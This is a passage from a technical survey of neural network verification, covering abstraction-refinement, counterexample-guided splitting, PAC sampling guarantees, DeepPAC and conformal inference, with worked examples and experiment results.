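They also compared NARv with the 2019 method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries per radius, with a one-hour limit. At radius 0.01, all versions solved between 884 and 892 queries, but NARv averaged 50 seconds, while the older method averaged 629 when it stopped merging early and 1,373 when it did not. At radius 0.04, NARv solved 886 queries, while the older method solved 327 with early stopping and 233 without. Stopping early helped the older method in these tests, contrary to what Elboher and colleagues had found.

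### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) shrinks the network without merging neurons. Its tool, CNN-Abs, computes a range for each neuron in a late convolutional or max-pooling layer, cuts the neuron's incoming connections and treats it as a free input within that range. The neuron's real value always lies in the range, so the smaller network can produce every output of the original. CNN-Abs can then remove earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. Convolutional layers suit this method because each neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer, so cutting one neuron's inputs can make a cone of earlier neurons unnecessary.

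In the example, cutting h1 and allowing it to range from 0 to 2 lets y reach 3, as freezing it does. Cutting all three neurons lets y reach 4, which gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the margin, the same as the box's. CNN-Abs refines the network by reconnecting neurons in order of importance. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried several ways of ranking the neurons, such as by distance from the image's centre or by average activity on test images, and found that the choice made little difference.

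CNN-Abs was compared with Marabou alone on 900 robustness queries over three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. With a one-hour limit per query, CNN-Abs solved 1.13 times as many queries, and its average running time was 15.7% lower on those that both solved. CNN-Abs also used new linear bounds for max pooling, so cutting connections may not explain all of the improvement.

### Raising the forbidden level

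Merging often raises the output by a large amount everywhere. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed raising the forbidden level c too. Let L be a lower bound on the merged network's output over the region and U an upper bound on the original's. If L is greater than U, merging has raised the output by at least d = L − U for every input in the region, so the solver can use c + d instead of c.

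In the paper's example, the original network's output lies between 680 and 714, the merged network's output lies between 1,400 and 1,470, and the limit is 800. The merged output exceeds this limit, but d is 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the limit for the merged network becomes 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,486, which proves the property without refinement.

However, the bound of 714 had already proved the property, because it is below 800. The same is true whenever d is positive. If the proof succeeds with the new limit, the merged output never exceeds c + L − U. Since that output is always at least L, this implies L ≤ c + L − U, and therefore U ≤ c. A verifier could have proved the property without a merged network by computing U and comparing it with c.

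Cohen and colleagues reported that their tool solved 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2019 method. On ACAS Xu, their tool solved 851 and the older method solved 397. When they computed L and U with simple intervals, their tool solved 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as without the new limit, and it reached 851 only with tighter bounds. Bounding the original network, a step the older method lacked, therefore seems to account for much of the gain. On one of three MNIST networks, their tool solved fewer queries than the older method, 529 compared with 595.

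### Reusing work between rounds

The basic loop restarts the solver after every refinement, although most of the network is unchanged. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, keep some of what the solver has learned. Suppose the solver has shown that no violation exists while a certain merged inc neuron is on, and a refinement then splits this neuron into v1 and v2. The solver can add the clause "v1 is off or v2 is off" to the new query, for the following reason:

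1. Suppose some input violated the property in the refined network with v1 and v2 both on.
2. The merged network's output for that input is at least as high, so the input would violate the property there too.
3. The merged neuron's input is at least that of v1, so the merged neuron would be on. The solver has already ruled this out.

Once the solver tries "v1 on", the clause forces v2 off and saves a split. In the example there is nothing to reuse, because the merged neuron is on at the spurious counterexample. The clause has to be translated because the network changes, unlike in the clause reuse described earlier for a shrinking input region, where the network stays the same. The solver must also be modified to store and read these clauses. One of the main attractions of the 2019 method is that it works with any solver as it stands, and this modification gives that up.

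### When refinement ends at the full network

The loop always ends if every solver call does, because there are only finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case, it restores the full network after many queries that didn't settle the question. An ACAS Xu network with 1,200 neurons after copying can shrink to 24, so restoring it may take up to 1,176 splits, with a solver run after each one. The restored network may also be larger than the one the user wanted to verify, because it still contains the copied neurons.

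This problem occurs in practice. In the 2019 safety tests, the network on which the loop succeeded had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310. On robustness queries, Liu, Xing and colleagues measured averages of 684 to 887 hidden neurons for the same method, compared with 300 in the original networks and 210 to 271 with NARv. These averages cover only the queries that the methods solved. Elboher and colleagues argue that even the enlarged networks were easier to verify, presumably because many neurons remained merged. The running times on the safety queries support their argument.

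If the property is false, every smaller network violates it too, so the loop cannot finish with an early proof. It has to find an input that also violates the property in the original network. In the CNN-Abs experiments, most proofs finished on small networks after few refinements, but queries with a real counterexample often required refining back to the full network. CNN-Abs proved 61 properties on which Marabou alone timed out, but it was no faster at finding counterexamples. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective. Running an attack before the loop would catch many false properties much sooner.

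### What newer solvers imply for the speed-ups

All of these comparisons used Marabou or Planet, another exact solver from the same period. The median of 63,671 seconds for Marabou alone is nearly 18 hours, far above the competition's current limit of about two minutes per ACAS Xu query. Marabou has also changed a great deal since then. The large speed-ups therefore show that a smaller network helped the solvers of that time, but they are weak evidence of how much it would help a current solver.

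NARv's results suggest that the gain would shrink with a faster solver. At radius 0.02, where Marabou was already fast, NARv increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds. Liu, Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help with easy queries, and a faster solver makes more queries easy. They left combining NARv with verifiers based on abstract interpretation to future work.

Current verifiers also get a quick, coarse answer without shrinking the network, by combining bound propagation with branch and bound. In the example, solving the merged network exactly gives a lower bound of only −5.5 on the margin, while interval arithmetic on the original network gives −2.5 with a few additions. Merging could still help if it removed many unstable neurons with little loss of precision, but testing this would require comparing a modern branch-and-bound verifier with and without merging.

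## Counterexample-guided refinement of sets and relaxations

The refinement loop used for merged networks can also refine the analysis while leaving the network unchanged. The verifier starts with an approximate star or linear bounds, which enclose every unstable ReLU loosely. If this produces a spurious counterexample, the verifier identifies the neurons whose enclosures allowed it and handles only those exactly, usually by splitting.

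### Finding the neurons behind a false alarm

The approximate star gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the example's margin. Several inputs reach this value, and each can serve as the counterexample:

| Input | h1, h2, h3 in the star | h1, h2, h3 in the network | Gaps | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 |
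| (1, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |

The gaps in each row add up to the difference between the real margin and −0.5, so they account for the whole error. None of them involves h3, because the margin rises with h3 and the lowest margin therefore uses the smallest h3 that the triangle allows, which is the exact value, max(0, x1). Splitting h3 would not remove any of these counterexamples.

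The choice between h1 and h2 depends on the counterexample. At (1, 0) they are equally responsible, whereas at (1, 1) only h2 is. In a deeper network, a neuron's value can also be wrong because its input from an earlier neuron is wrong. To isolate the neuron's own error, one compares its output with the ReLU of its input, both taken from the relaxation.

### Tracing a counterexample through star sets

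Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, finds the responsible neuron by working backwards from the unsafe output. The method, which Link built into the C++ library HyPro, stores every star it computes in a tree and repeats four steps:

1. Run the approximate star analysis and use the SMT solver Z3 to search the final stars for an unsafe point. If there is none, the property holds.
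2. Trace the unsafe point back one operation at a time. An affine layer does not change the coefficients, so the same coefficients give the earlier point. For a ReLU, a positive output must come from an equal input, and an output of zero from an input of at most zero. Z3 checks whether the previous star contains a matching point.
3. If the trace reaches the input region, the counterexample is real. If it stops at a ReLU, that ReLU's approximation introduced the counterexample.
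4. Replace that approximation with an exact split, recompute everything that follows it and start again.

In the example, the unsafe point at (1, 0) has h1 = h2 = 1.5 and h3 = 1. Undoing the third ReLU requires x1 = 1, which the previous star allows. Undoing the second also requires x1 − x2 = 1.5, so x2 = −0.5. At that input, h1 can be at most 1.25 in the star, below the required 1.5, so no matching point exists and the trace stops at h2.

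After the split on h2, the star with h2 on still has a margin of −0.5, at (1, −1). Tracing this point leads to h1. The analysis handles h1 before h2, so splitting h1 discards the earlier split on h2, and the verifier must repeat that split in both halves. If Z3 returned the worst point every time, the loop would compute nine final stars before proving the property, while the direct search in the branch-and-bound example needed seven bounds. Link also describes a version that completes only one more branch of the tree in each round, so it does less work before finding the next approximation to replace.

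The loop ends if Z3 answers every query, because there are finitely many steps to refine and refining one can discard exact steps below it in the tree but never above it. In the worst case, the verifier performs the full exact star analysis. The method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU and the four other piecewise linear functions that Link covers.

Tracing can take many solver calls, so Link first tries to undo all the ReLUs of a layer with a single query. If this fails, a binary search finds the ReLU responsible. In a layer of 50 neurons, the search takes about six further queries, whereas checking the neurons one by one could take 50. Z3 computes with exact fractions, and some counterexamples had hundreds of digits. Link tried to make Z3 return shorter ones, but this made the queries so hard that verification became infeasible.

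Link tested the method on drone, sonar and thermostat benchmarks and reported that it can be faster than exact analysis alone. This comparison measures the benefit of approximating most neurons, but not whether tracing chooses better neurons than a simpler rule would.

### Refining in a fixed order

A tool that combines several levels of approximation with exact analysis, as nnenum does, needs a rule for what to make exact when an approximation fails. Link contrasts tracing with a method that Stanley Bak, a member of the nnenum team, published in 2021. Bak's method makes the first approximated step exact, whichever counterexample the analysis found. In the example, it makes h1 exact and then h2. The method needs no tracing, and it never discards a split, because all the exact steps come before the approximate ones. But the first neuron in the order may have nothing to do with the failure.

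### When a split is counterexample-guided

Branch and bound also tightens the analysis by splitting neurons, and it may produce the same tree as a CEGAR loop. One can distinguish them by checking whether a different counterexample can change which neuron is split when the network, region and bounds stay the same. If it can't, the counterexample is not guiding the choice of neuron.

Another rule is to always split the neuron with the largest triangle. In the example, the triangles of h1 and h2 each have area 2, and that of h3 has area 0.5. The rule splits h1 and then h2, which gives the same tree of seven bounds as before. It would split h1 first whether the counterexample was (1, 1) or (1, −1). A rule that uses the gaps would choose h2 for (1, 1) and h1 for (1, −1), so only the gap rule is counterexample-guided, even though both lead to a proof of the same size.

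The difference affects the amount of work if the largest triangle is harmless. Keep the three neurons and the square, but let the margin be

m = 0.25 + h1 + h2 − h3.

Its true minimum is 0.25, at (0, 0). The approximate star gives −0.25 at the same point, where h1 and h2 have their correct value of 0 but h3 is 0.5 instead of 0. Because only h3 is wrong at this counterexample, it is split first. This gives two cases with a bound of 0.25 each, so the proof takes three bounds in total. The area rule still splits h1 first and then h2, and two of the resulting four cases remain open until it splits h3. It needs 11 bounds in total, as does the rule that refines the first approximated step.

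A fixed rule could also pick h3, without a counterexample, if it considered the sign of each neuron's effect on the margin. The looseness of a neuron's upper line can lower the star's minimum margin only if a larger value of that neuron lowers the margin, which here is true only of h3. An experiment therefore has to compare counterexamples with a good fixed rule to show that they help.

### Choosing neurons by their relevance

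In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) compared two counterexample-guided rules with a fixed one in their star-based tool NeVer2. The fixed rule, which they call "mixed", goes through the network once. At each layer, it computes the triangles after refining the earlier layers, then splits the neuron with the largest one.

The counterexample-guided version first runs the approximate star. If the output set contains unsafe points, it picks one at random and searches for an input that produces a similar output. The search samples points around a starting input, moves to the one whose output is closest to the chosen unsafe point, and repeats. If it finds a real violation, the property is false. Otherwise, layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's outputs, estimates how much each neuron contributed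 to the output for the input the search found. One variant multiplies each neuron's relevance by its triangle's area and splits the six highest-scoring neurons in the network. The other uses relevance to adjust the mixed ranking and splits one neuron per layer.

The tool then runs the analysis once more and stops. It therefore terminates whenever both analyses do, but it is incomplete because it does not look for a second counterexample.

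Demarchi and Guidotti tested the rules on nine ACAS Xu queries that the approximate star could not settle. All nine properties hold, and every rule split six neurons. They ran the counterexample-guided variants ten times each because of the random sampling:

| Rule | Queries proved in every run | Successful runs out of 90 | Mean time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 9 | – | 6 to 15 s |
| Relevance times area | 4 | 58 | 10 to 17 s |
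| Mixed ranking adjusted by relevance | 4 | 55 | 7 to 14 s |

With the same number of splits, the fixed rule did better. Demarchi and Guidotti suggest this is because the mixed rule recomputes the triangles as it goes, while the other two rank the neurons before refining anything. The experiment changes two things at once, so it cannot show that counterexamples are useless.

Relevance is also a poor substitute for the gap. At (1, 0) in the example, h1 and h2 each subtract 1 from the margin and h3 adds 1, so all three have relevance of the same magnitude, even though the relaxation is exact for h3.

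### Branching on the gap at the counterexample

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the gap itself to choose the next neuron to split. Their method, DRG-BaB, replaces α,β-CROWN's rule for making this choice but computes bounds the same way.

Solving a linear program for each case would give the relaxation's worst point, but that is too slow when a GPU processes thousands of cases in parallel. An attack is faster, but a failed attack returns an input that may not violate even the relaxation. Li and colleagues instead reuse the linear function that bounds the margin from below. Its minimum over a box is at a corner, where each input with a non-negative coefficient takes its lower limit and every other input takes its upper limit. The verifier runs the network on this corner, and if the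 margin there is positive, the corner is a spurious counterexample and determines the next split. Neuron splits can restrict a case to part of the input box, so the corner may lie outside that part.

Let A be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the bound. Its score at the counterexample is

|A| × (upper line − ReLU) if A is negative, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues leave out errors in the lower line, which the bound uses when A is positive, because α-CROWN can reduce them by adjusting the slope α. They use splits only for errors in the upper line, which is fixed by the neuron's range.

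In the example, with α = 0 for h3, the bound is m ≥ −0.5 − x1, and the rule gives the corner (1, −1). At that corner, h1, h2 and h3 are 1, 2 and 0 in the relaxation, with a margin of −1.5, while their real values are 0, 2 and 1. The gap is 1 for both h1 and h3, so a score that counted both kinds of error would rank them equally. But raising α to 1 removes the error in h3 without a split and lifts the bound to −0.5. Li and colleagues' score is 1 for h1 and 0 for h3, so it selects h1.

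They tested this decision on three CIFAR-10 networks. Of the 292 queries compared, leaving out lower-line errors reduced the number of branches on 124, made no difference on 167 and increased it on one. On the Base network, the average fell from 43,855 branches to 578 on queries that both versions solved. This is strong evidence for ignoring errors that the optimiser can correct, but it does not show what the counterexample adds, because both versions used one.

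### How much the counterexample contributes

Li and colleagues also compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR and FSB, two established rules that do not use a counterexample. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time:

| Benchmark | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
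| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB was faster than BaBSR on two benchmarks and slower on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and was the fastest on three. The large reduction on Deep comes from a minority of queries, since at least half needed no branching with DRG-BaB. On Wide, DRG-BaB used no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of queries, but a few very large searches raised its average.

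Li and colleagues motivate the method with two neurons that affect the margin equally. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4. At the counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0, so the gap between the relaxed and exact outputs is 1 for A and 2 for B. A rule that splits the widest range would choose A, although B causes more of the error. However, a fixed rule that compares each neuron's largest possible gap, which occurs at an input of zero, would choose B without using the counterexample, because these gaps are 1.8 for A and 2 for B.

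A further experiment separates the effect of the counterexample from the rest of the score. It keeps the coefficients and changes only the place where the verifier measures the gap:

| Where the verifier measures the gap | Mean branches, Deep | Mean branches, Wide |
|---|---|---|
| At the counterexample | 8 | 52,884 |
| At the centre of the region | 11 | 79,847 |
| At no particular input, using the upper line's height at zero | 11,385 | 96,097 |

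This is the most direct evidence that counterexamples are a better guide for refinement. Using the counterexample instead of the centre reduced the branches on Wide by about a third and the mean time from 45 seconds to 31. The medians did not improve. They were 0 on Deep for all three versions, and on Wide they were 4 with either the counterexample or the centre and 3 without an input. The advantage is therefore confined to hard queries, a few of which can change a mean considerably.

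The coefficients mattered far more than the location. When Li and colleagues replaced them with the real network's gradient at the counterexample, the average number of branches rose to about 311,000 on Deep and 695,000 on Wide. One reason is that the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero, even when the ReLU's loose enclosure contributes to the failure. These results suggest that a counterexample can improve a good score but does not replace one. FSB, which tries out splits in advance, remains the better choice on most of the benchmarks tested.

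### Shrinking the input region

CORA, the zonotope-based toolbox, uses the unsafe outputs to narrow the input region. It considers all the inputs that could still be unsafe according to the relaxation, rather than a single counterexample. In a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, CORA's developers say that the tool repeatedly encloses this set. Inputs outside the enclosure need no further analysis, because the relaxation already proves that their margin is positive. The remaining region is smaller, so the next relaxation is tighter.

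The triangle relaxation shows how this can work on the original example. For a given input, it puts the margin at or above −0.5 − x1 + max(0, x1). This is positive whenever x1 is below −0.5, so the verifier can discard that part of the square, recompute the ranges of h1 and h2 and repeat:

| Range of x1 | Lower bound on the margin | Inputs that may still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 | x1 ≥ −0.5 |
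| −0.5 to 1 | −0.36 | x1 ≥ −0.188 |
| −0.188 to 1 | −0.25 | x1 ≥ 0.038 |
| 0.038 to 1 | −0.15 | x1 ≥ 0.574 |
| 0.574 to 1 | 0.15 | none |

Five bounds prove the network robust without splitting, although x2 keeps its full range throughout. The result depends on the relaxation. With a zonotope, the first round would remove nothing, because the lower bound for a given input is −0.5 − 0.5x1, which is never positive on the square. CORA combines the procedure with input and neuron splitting, which can provide smaller regions where the procedure does make progress.

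Another refinement method in CORA changes the network instead of keeping the original weights and shrinking the input region. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that it removes neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer's constants to cover their possible contributions. In the example, h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 2. Removing them leaves m = 1.5 + h3 − e, with e anywhere between 0 and 4, and the lower bound falls to −2.5. The method then has to refine the network to recover the lost precision.

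## PAC-style guarantees from sampling

Every method described so far needs the network's weights and slows down as the network grows. A sampling method only has to run the network, so it also works on very large networks and on those available only through a web service. However, its PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds how often the network fails on randomly drawn inputs, instead of covering every input.

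### Two parameters and a distribution

Under a PAC guarantee, the margin is zero or less on at most a fraction η of inputs drawn from a stated distribution, with confidence 1 − δ. In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the error η. The confidence describes the procedure, in that a network that fails on more than a fraction η of inputs has at most a δ chance of passing the test.

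The distribution matters as much as the two numbers. Suppose the constant in the example's margin is 0.99 instead of 1.5, which lowers the minimum margin to −0.01. The network now fails near the right edge of the square and near the right halves of the top and bottom edges. How often it fails depends on where the inputs come from:

| Distribution of inputs | Fraction with a margin of zero or less |
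|---|---|
| Uniform on the whole square | about 1% |
| Uniform on the inner square from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0% |
| One of the four corners, each equally likely | 50% |

A PAC guarantee is meaningless without a stated distribution. Most papers use the uniform distribution on the L-infinity ball, in which every pixel varies independently.

### How many samples are enough

The simplest test draws N independent inputs and passes the network if all of them have a positive margin. The required N follows in four steps:

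1. Suppose the true fraction of failing inputs, p, is greater than η.
2. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − η.
3. All N inputs pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which is less than (1 − η)^N.
4. This chance is at most δ if (1 − η)^N ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − η).

| Error η | Confidence 1 − δ | Samples needed if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 688 |
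| 0.001 | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 0.001 | 99.9999% | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9999% | about 13.8 million |

Dividing δ by a thousand only doubles the number of samples, whereas dividing η by a thousand multiplies it by a thousand. The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of inputs.

In the 0.99 version, 100 uniform samples miss all the counterexamples about 37% of the time, as with the thin strip in the earlier altered network. If all 100 samples pass, they support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 3% of inputs fail, which is true of this network. A test with 13,809 samples would almost certainly find a counterexample.

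The formula assumes that the tester fixes N in advance and draws new samples after training. Repeating a failed test until it passes invalidates the confidence level. Searching for the largest radius that passes also involves several tests, and their chances of error add up.

A sample that fails is a counterexample to robustness, but the failure rate may still be low. Estimating that rate takes many more samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²) for an estimate within η of the true rate. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 7.3 million samples instead of 13,809.

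### Failures that samples miss and attackers find

In the two-input example, failures that cover 1% of the square are hard to find with 100 samples but easy to find with an attack. An attack that starts at (0.2, 0) can lower the margin by raising x1, and after eight steps of 0.1 it reaches (1, 0), where the margin is −0.01.

The gap between sampling and attacks in their ability to find failures widens with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its margin is 0.5 minus their average, so it fails when the average is at least 0.5. When the inputs vary independently, high and low values mostly cancel out, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of such an average below 10^−42. The network will therefore almost certainly pass any feasible sampling test. Raising any input lowers the margin, however, so an attack can raise every input to 1 in a single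 step and bring the margin to −0.5.

The PAC guarantee for this network is correct, and it would still hold with far more failures. If each of the 784 pixels in an image can take 17 values, as with 8-bit pixels and a radius of 8/255, the ball contains about 10^964 images. An error of 0.001 allows more than 10^961 of them to fail.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples relies on the same adding-up of tiny changes, which independent random changes hardly ever produce.

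### DeepPAC: learning a simple model of the margin

The sampling test uses only whether each margin is positive and ignores how the margins change from one input to another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, use that information too. Their tool, DeepPAC, works in three stages:

1. Draw N inputs from the ball, run the network on them and record the margins.
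2. Fit an affine function g, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so that the largest difference between g and the recorded margins is as small as possible. Call this difference λ.
3. Find the minimum of g over the whole ball. If it is greater than λ, the test succeeds.

The third stage is the same easy calculation as the last step of CROWN.

The guarantee for the second stage comes from scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering. Ideally, g would stay within λ of the margin at every input in the ball, which gives infinitely many constraints. Each constraint is linear in the unknown weights, even though the network is not linear in its inputs. The scenario approach keeps only the constraints from N random inputs and solves the resulting linear program. If k is the number of unknowns and

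N ≥ (2/η) × (ln(1/δ) + k),

then with confidence 1 − δ the solution violates the original constraints on at most a fraction η of inputs. The number of unknowns matters because a more flexible function can fit the samples closely without fitting the rest of the ball.

For a network with two inputs, the unknowns are three coefficients and λ. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, learning them requires 2,182 samples, compared with 688 for the simple test. In an example of this size, Li and colleagues learned a function equivalent to g = 22.4 − 2.8x1 + 9.1x2, with λ = 9.8. The minimum of g on the square is 10.5, at (1, −1), which exceeds λ by about 0.7, so the test succeeds.

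### PAC robustness and PAC-model robustness

Li and colleagues call a network PAC robust if, with the stated confidence, at most a fraction η of inputs fail. They call it PAC-model robust if the learned function g minus λ is positive throughout the ball. PAC-model robustness implies PAC robustness because g is within λ of the margin on all but a fraction η of inputs, and wherever it is, the margin is at least g − λ, which is positive.

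The 784-input network is a counterexample to the converse. It is PAC robust, but its margin is an affine function, so DeepPAC can learn it exactly with λ = 0. The minimum of g is then −0.5, at the corner where all inputs are 1, and the test correctly fails. DeepPAC finds this corner without sampling near it, because g extrapolates the trend in the samples to the rest of the ball.

However, the guarantee does not cover this extrapolation. For the real network, a successful test implies only that at most a fraction η of inputs fail. A dip in the margin so narrow that no sample hits it does not affect g. PAC-model robustness is a better filter because it is harder to satisfy, but it does not rule out counterexamples.

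DeepPAC can also reject a robust network. On the original example network, the margin ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. If the fit used every input in the square, the smallest possible λ would be 0.5, and both g = 1 and g = 1 − x1 would achieve it. The constant function gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the margin, which is exact. The sloping function gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the test fails. The solver may return either function, since both minimise λ.

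### Fitting the model to large images

The full linear program soon becomes too large. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and nine rival classes, it has 7,065 variables and more than 630,000 constraints even at an error of 0.4, and it ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. Li and colleagues therefore split the work:

- They fit each rival class separately, then draw new samples to compute one λ for all classes. Since λ is the only unknown left, 1,582 new samples are enough for η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.
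- They use a first batch of samples to find the pixels with the largest weights and a second batch to refit only those weights.
- For large photographs, they first give all pixels in a 7 by 7 block the same weight in each colour channel. They then divide the most important quarter of the blocks into smaller ones and repeat.

A poor early fit does not invalidate the guarantee, because the final λ comes from new samples. A poor fit only makes λ larger and the test harder to pass.

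### What the DeepPAC experiments found

The main experiment compared four ways of estimating the maximal safe radius on 12 MNIST networks, with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 for the two statistical tools, DeepPAC and PROVERO. ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, gave a proven lower bound. Projected gradient descent gave an upper bound, since a network is not robust at any radius where the attack succeeds. PROVERO, which tests for PAC robustness, usually reported radii above 100 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, larger than the radii at which the attack found counterexamples. DeepPAC's estimates mostly lay between the two bounds.

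This shows that PROVERO's results cannot be read as ordinary robustness radii. They may still be correct, since PAC robustness allows counterexamples. DeepPAC's estimates are more plausible, but the true radius may lie anywhere between the two limits, so some may still be too high.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that raising the error from 0.01 to 0.1, or lowering the confidence from 99.9% to 90%, changed the estimated radius by at most 1 on the pixel scale. Reducing the first batch from 20,000 samples to 5,000 lowered the radius by up to 3. The quality of the affine fit therefore affected the radius more than the error and confidence levels did.

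DeepPAC also handled two ResNet50 networks that ERAN did not support, both for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs. At a radius of 4/255, it found 30 of 50 images from ten classes PAC-model robust for one network and 29 for the other, in under 30 minutes per image. With all 1,000 classes, the counts fell to 10 and 6. To save time, the 1,000-class version fitted a single function to the margin over the strongest rival, which is further from affine. An attack in the ten-class setting found only one counterexample for each network, so most of the images that DeepPAC rejected remained undecided.

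The last test used Baidu's image recognition service, whose weights were not available. DeepPAC could not show that a photograph of a dandelion kept its label within a radius of 5/255, so it tested the corner of that region where the learned function was lowest. The service labelled that image "sky", which made it a real counterexample, found using 49,600 queries.

These 2021 comparisons used the formal verifiers of that time. They still illustrate the difference between the two PAC definitions, but they don't show how far exact or abstract methods can scale today.

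### Conformal inference for reachable sets

Star sets and zonotopes enclose every output a network can produce on a region. Conformal inference gives a probabilistic version, a set that contains the output for most random inputs. The method does not need an affine model or knowledge of the network's structure.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The verifier draws n calibration inputs from the chosen distribution and scores each one by how far its output lies from a reference value. The r-th smallest score becomes the limit. A new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its score stays within the limit with probability at least r/(n + 1).

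This probability is an average over all possible calibration sets. The limit from a particular set may cover fewer new inputs than average, so Hashemi and colleagues also compute the confidence that it covers more than a fraction 1 − η of them. With n = 999 and η = 0.01, position 990 is enough for the average guarantee, but it gives a confidence of only about 54%. Using position 999, the largest score, raises the confidence to 99.996%. The failure probability is then 0.99^999, calculated in the same way as for the simple sampling test.

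For the example network, let the score be 1.5 minus the margin. The scores range from 0 to 1, and the largest of 999 uniform samples is typically about 0.999. The conformal set for the margin then runs from about 0.501 to 1.5. It leaves out the true minimum of 0.5, which any sound method must include.

### Segmentation networks

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for instance to mark the lungs in an X-ray. A verifier therefore has to decide many robustness queries at once. If it gives each pixel its own probabilistic guarantee, the error probabilities add up. With 100,000 pixels, an error probability of 0.01 for the whole image requires one of 0.0000001 per pixel. Conformal inference can avoid this by using one score for the whole output, such as the largest deviation at any pixel.

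The simplest conformal set is a box around all the scores of all the pixels. Like the boxes in abstract interpretation, it loses the dependencies between outputs. An earlier method by the same group reduced this loss with a surrogate, a second function that approximates the network and whose outputs are easier to enclose. It works in three steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network as the surrogate and enclose its outputs with star sets.
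2. Use conformal inference to find a box that contains the difference between the two networks for most inputs.
3. Enlarge the surrogate's output set by this box.

The method works less well if the small network is a poor approximation, and training that network and analysing it with star sets both become impractical when many pixels can change. Hashemi and colleagues replace the small network with a "clipping block" at the end of the original one. They sample outputs, build a convex set around them and use this set as the surrogate's range. In the example, the sampled margins might range from 0.52 to 1.48. A new margin of 0.51 would be clipped to 0.52, and the 0.01 difference would count as the surrogate's error. Margins already inside the range have no error, so the final set needs little enlargement.

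Each pixel then receives one of three labels. It is robust if the lowest possible score of its original class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. It is non-robust if this holds for a different class instead, and unknown otherwise. A pixel whose class changes under only some perturbations is therefore unknown, even if there is a known counterexample.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on street scenes, lung X-rays and retinal scans, and reported much less conservative results than earlier methods. They used the same networks as the earlier work but let more pixels change, in some cases the whole image. The older method failed under these conditions because the star-set analysis of its small surrogate ran out of time or memory.

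Tumlin and colleagues say that the running time of NNV3's conformal mode depends on how long the network takes to process an input, whatever the architecture. n2v also has a conformal mode. Ladner and colleagues' result tables do not separate verified properties by mode, so they do not show whether any of the two tools' proofs in 2026 were only probabilistic.

### Estimating global robustness

A PAC guarantee can also cover more than the neighbourhood of one input. This requires a distribution over all relevant inputs, and the uniform distribution over all possible images is unsuitable because nearly all of them look like noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, generate handwritten characters with a probabilistic program, a model that produces realistic examples of a class by drawing random values in a structured order.

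The method samples generated images, then samples perturbed versions of each one. An image's local risk is the fraction of its perturbed versions that change the network's answer. An image counts as robust if its local risk is at most a threshold t, and the result is the share of generated images that are robust. With t = 0, an image counts as robust only if the probability that a perturbation changes the answer is zero.

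Plain sampling cannot measure very small local risks. If one perturbed version in 10^10 fails, 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Li and colleagues therefore use adaptive multi-level splitting, which is in effect a slow attack that also records how improbable each step is. The method starts with 200 perturbed images and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins. It copies these, moves the copies at random without letting their margins rise above the current level, and repeats. Each level is ten times rarer than the last, so reaching failures with a probability of 10^−15 takes about 15 levels instead of 10^15 samples.

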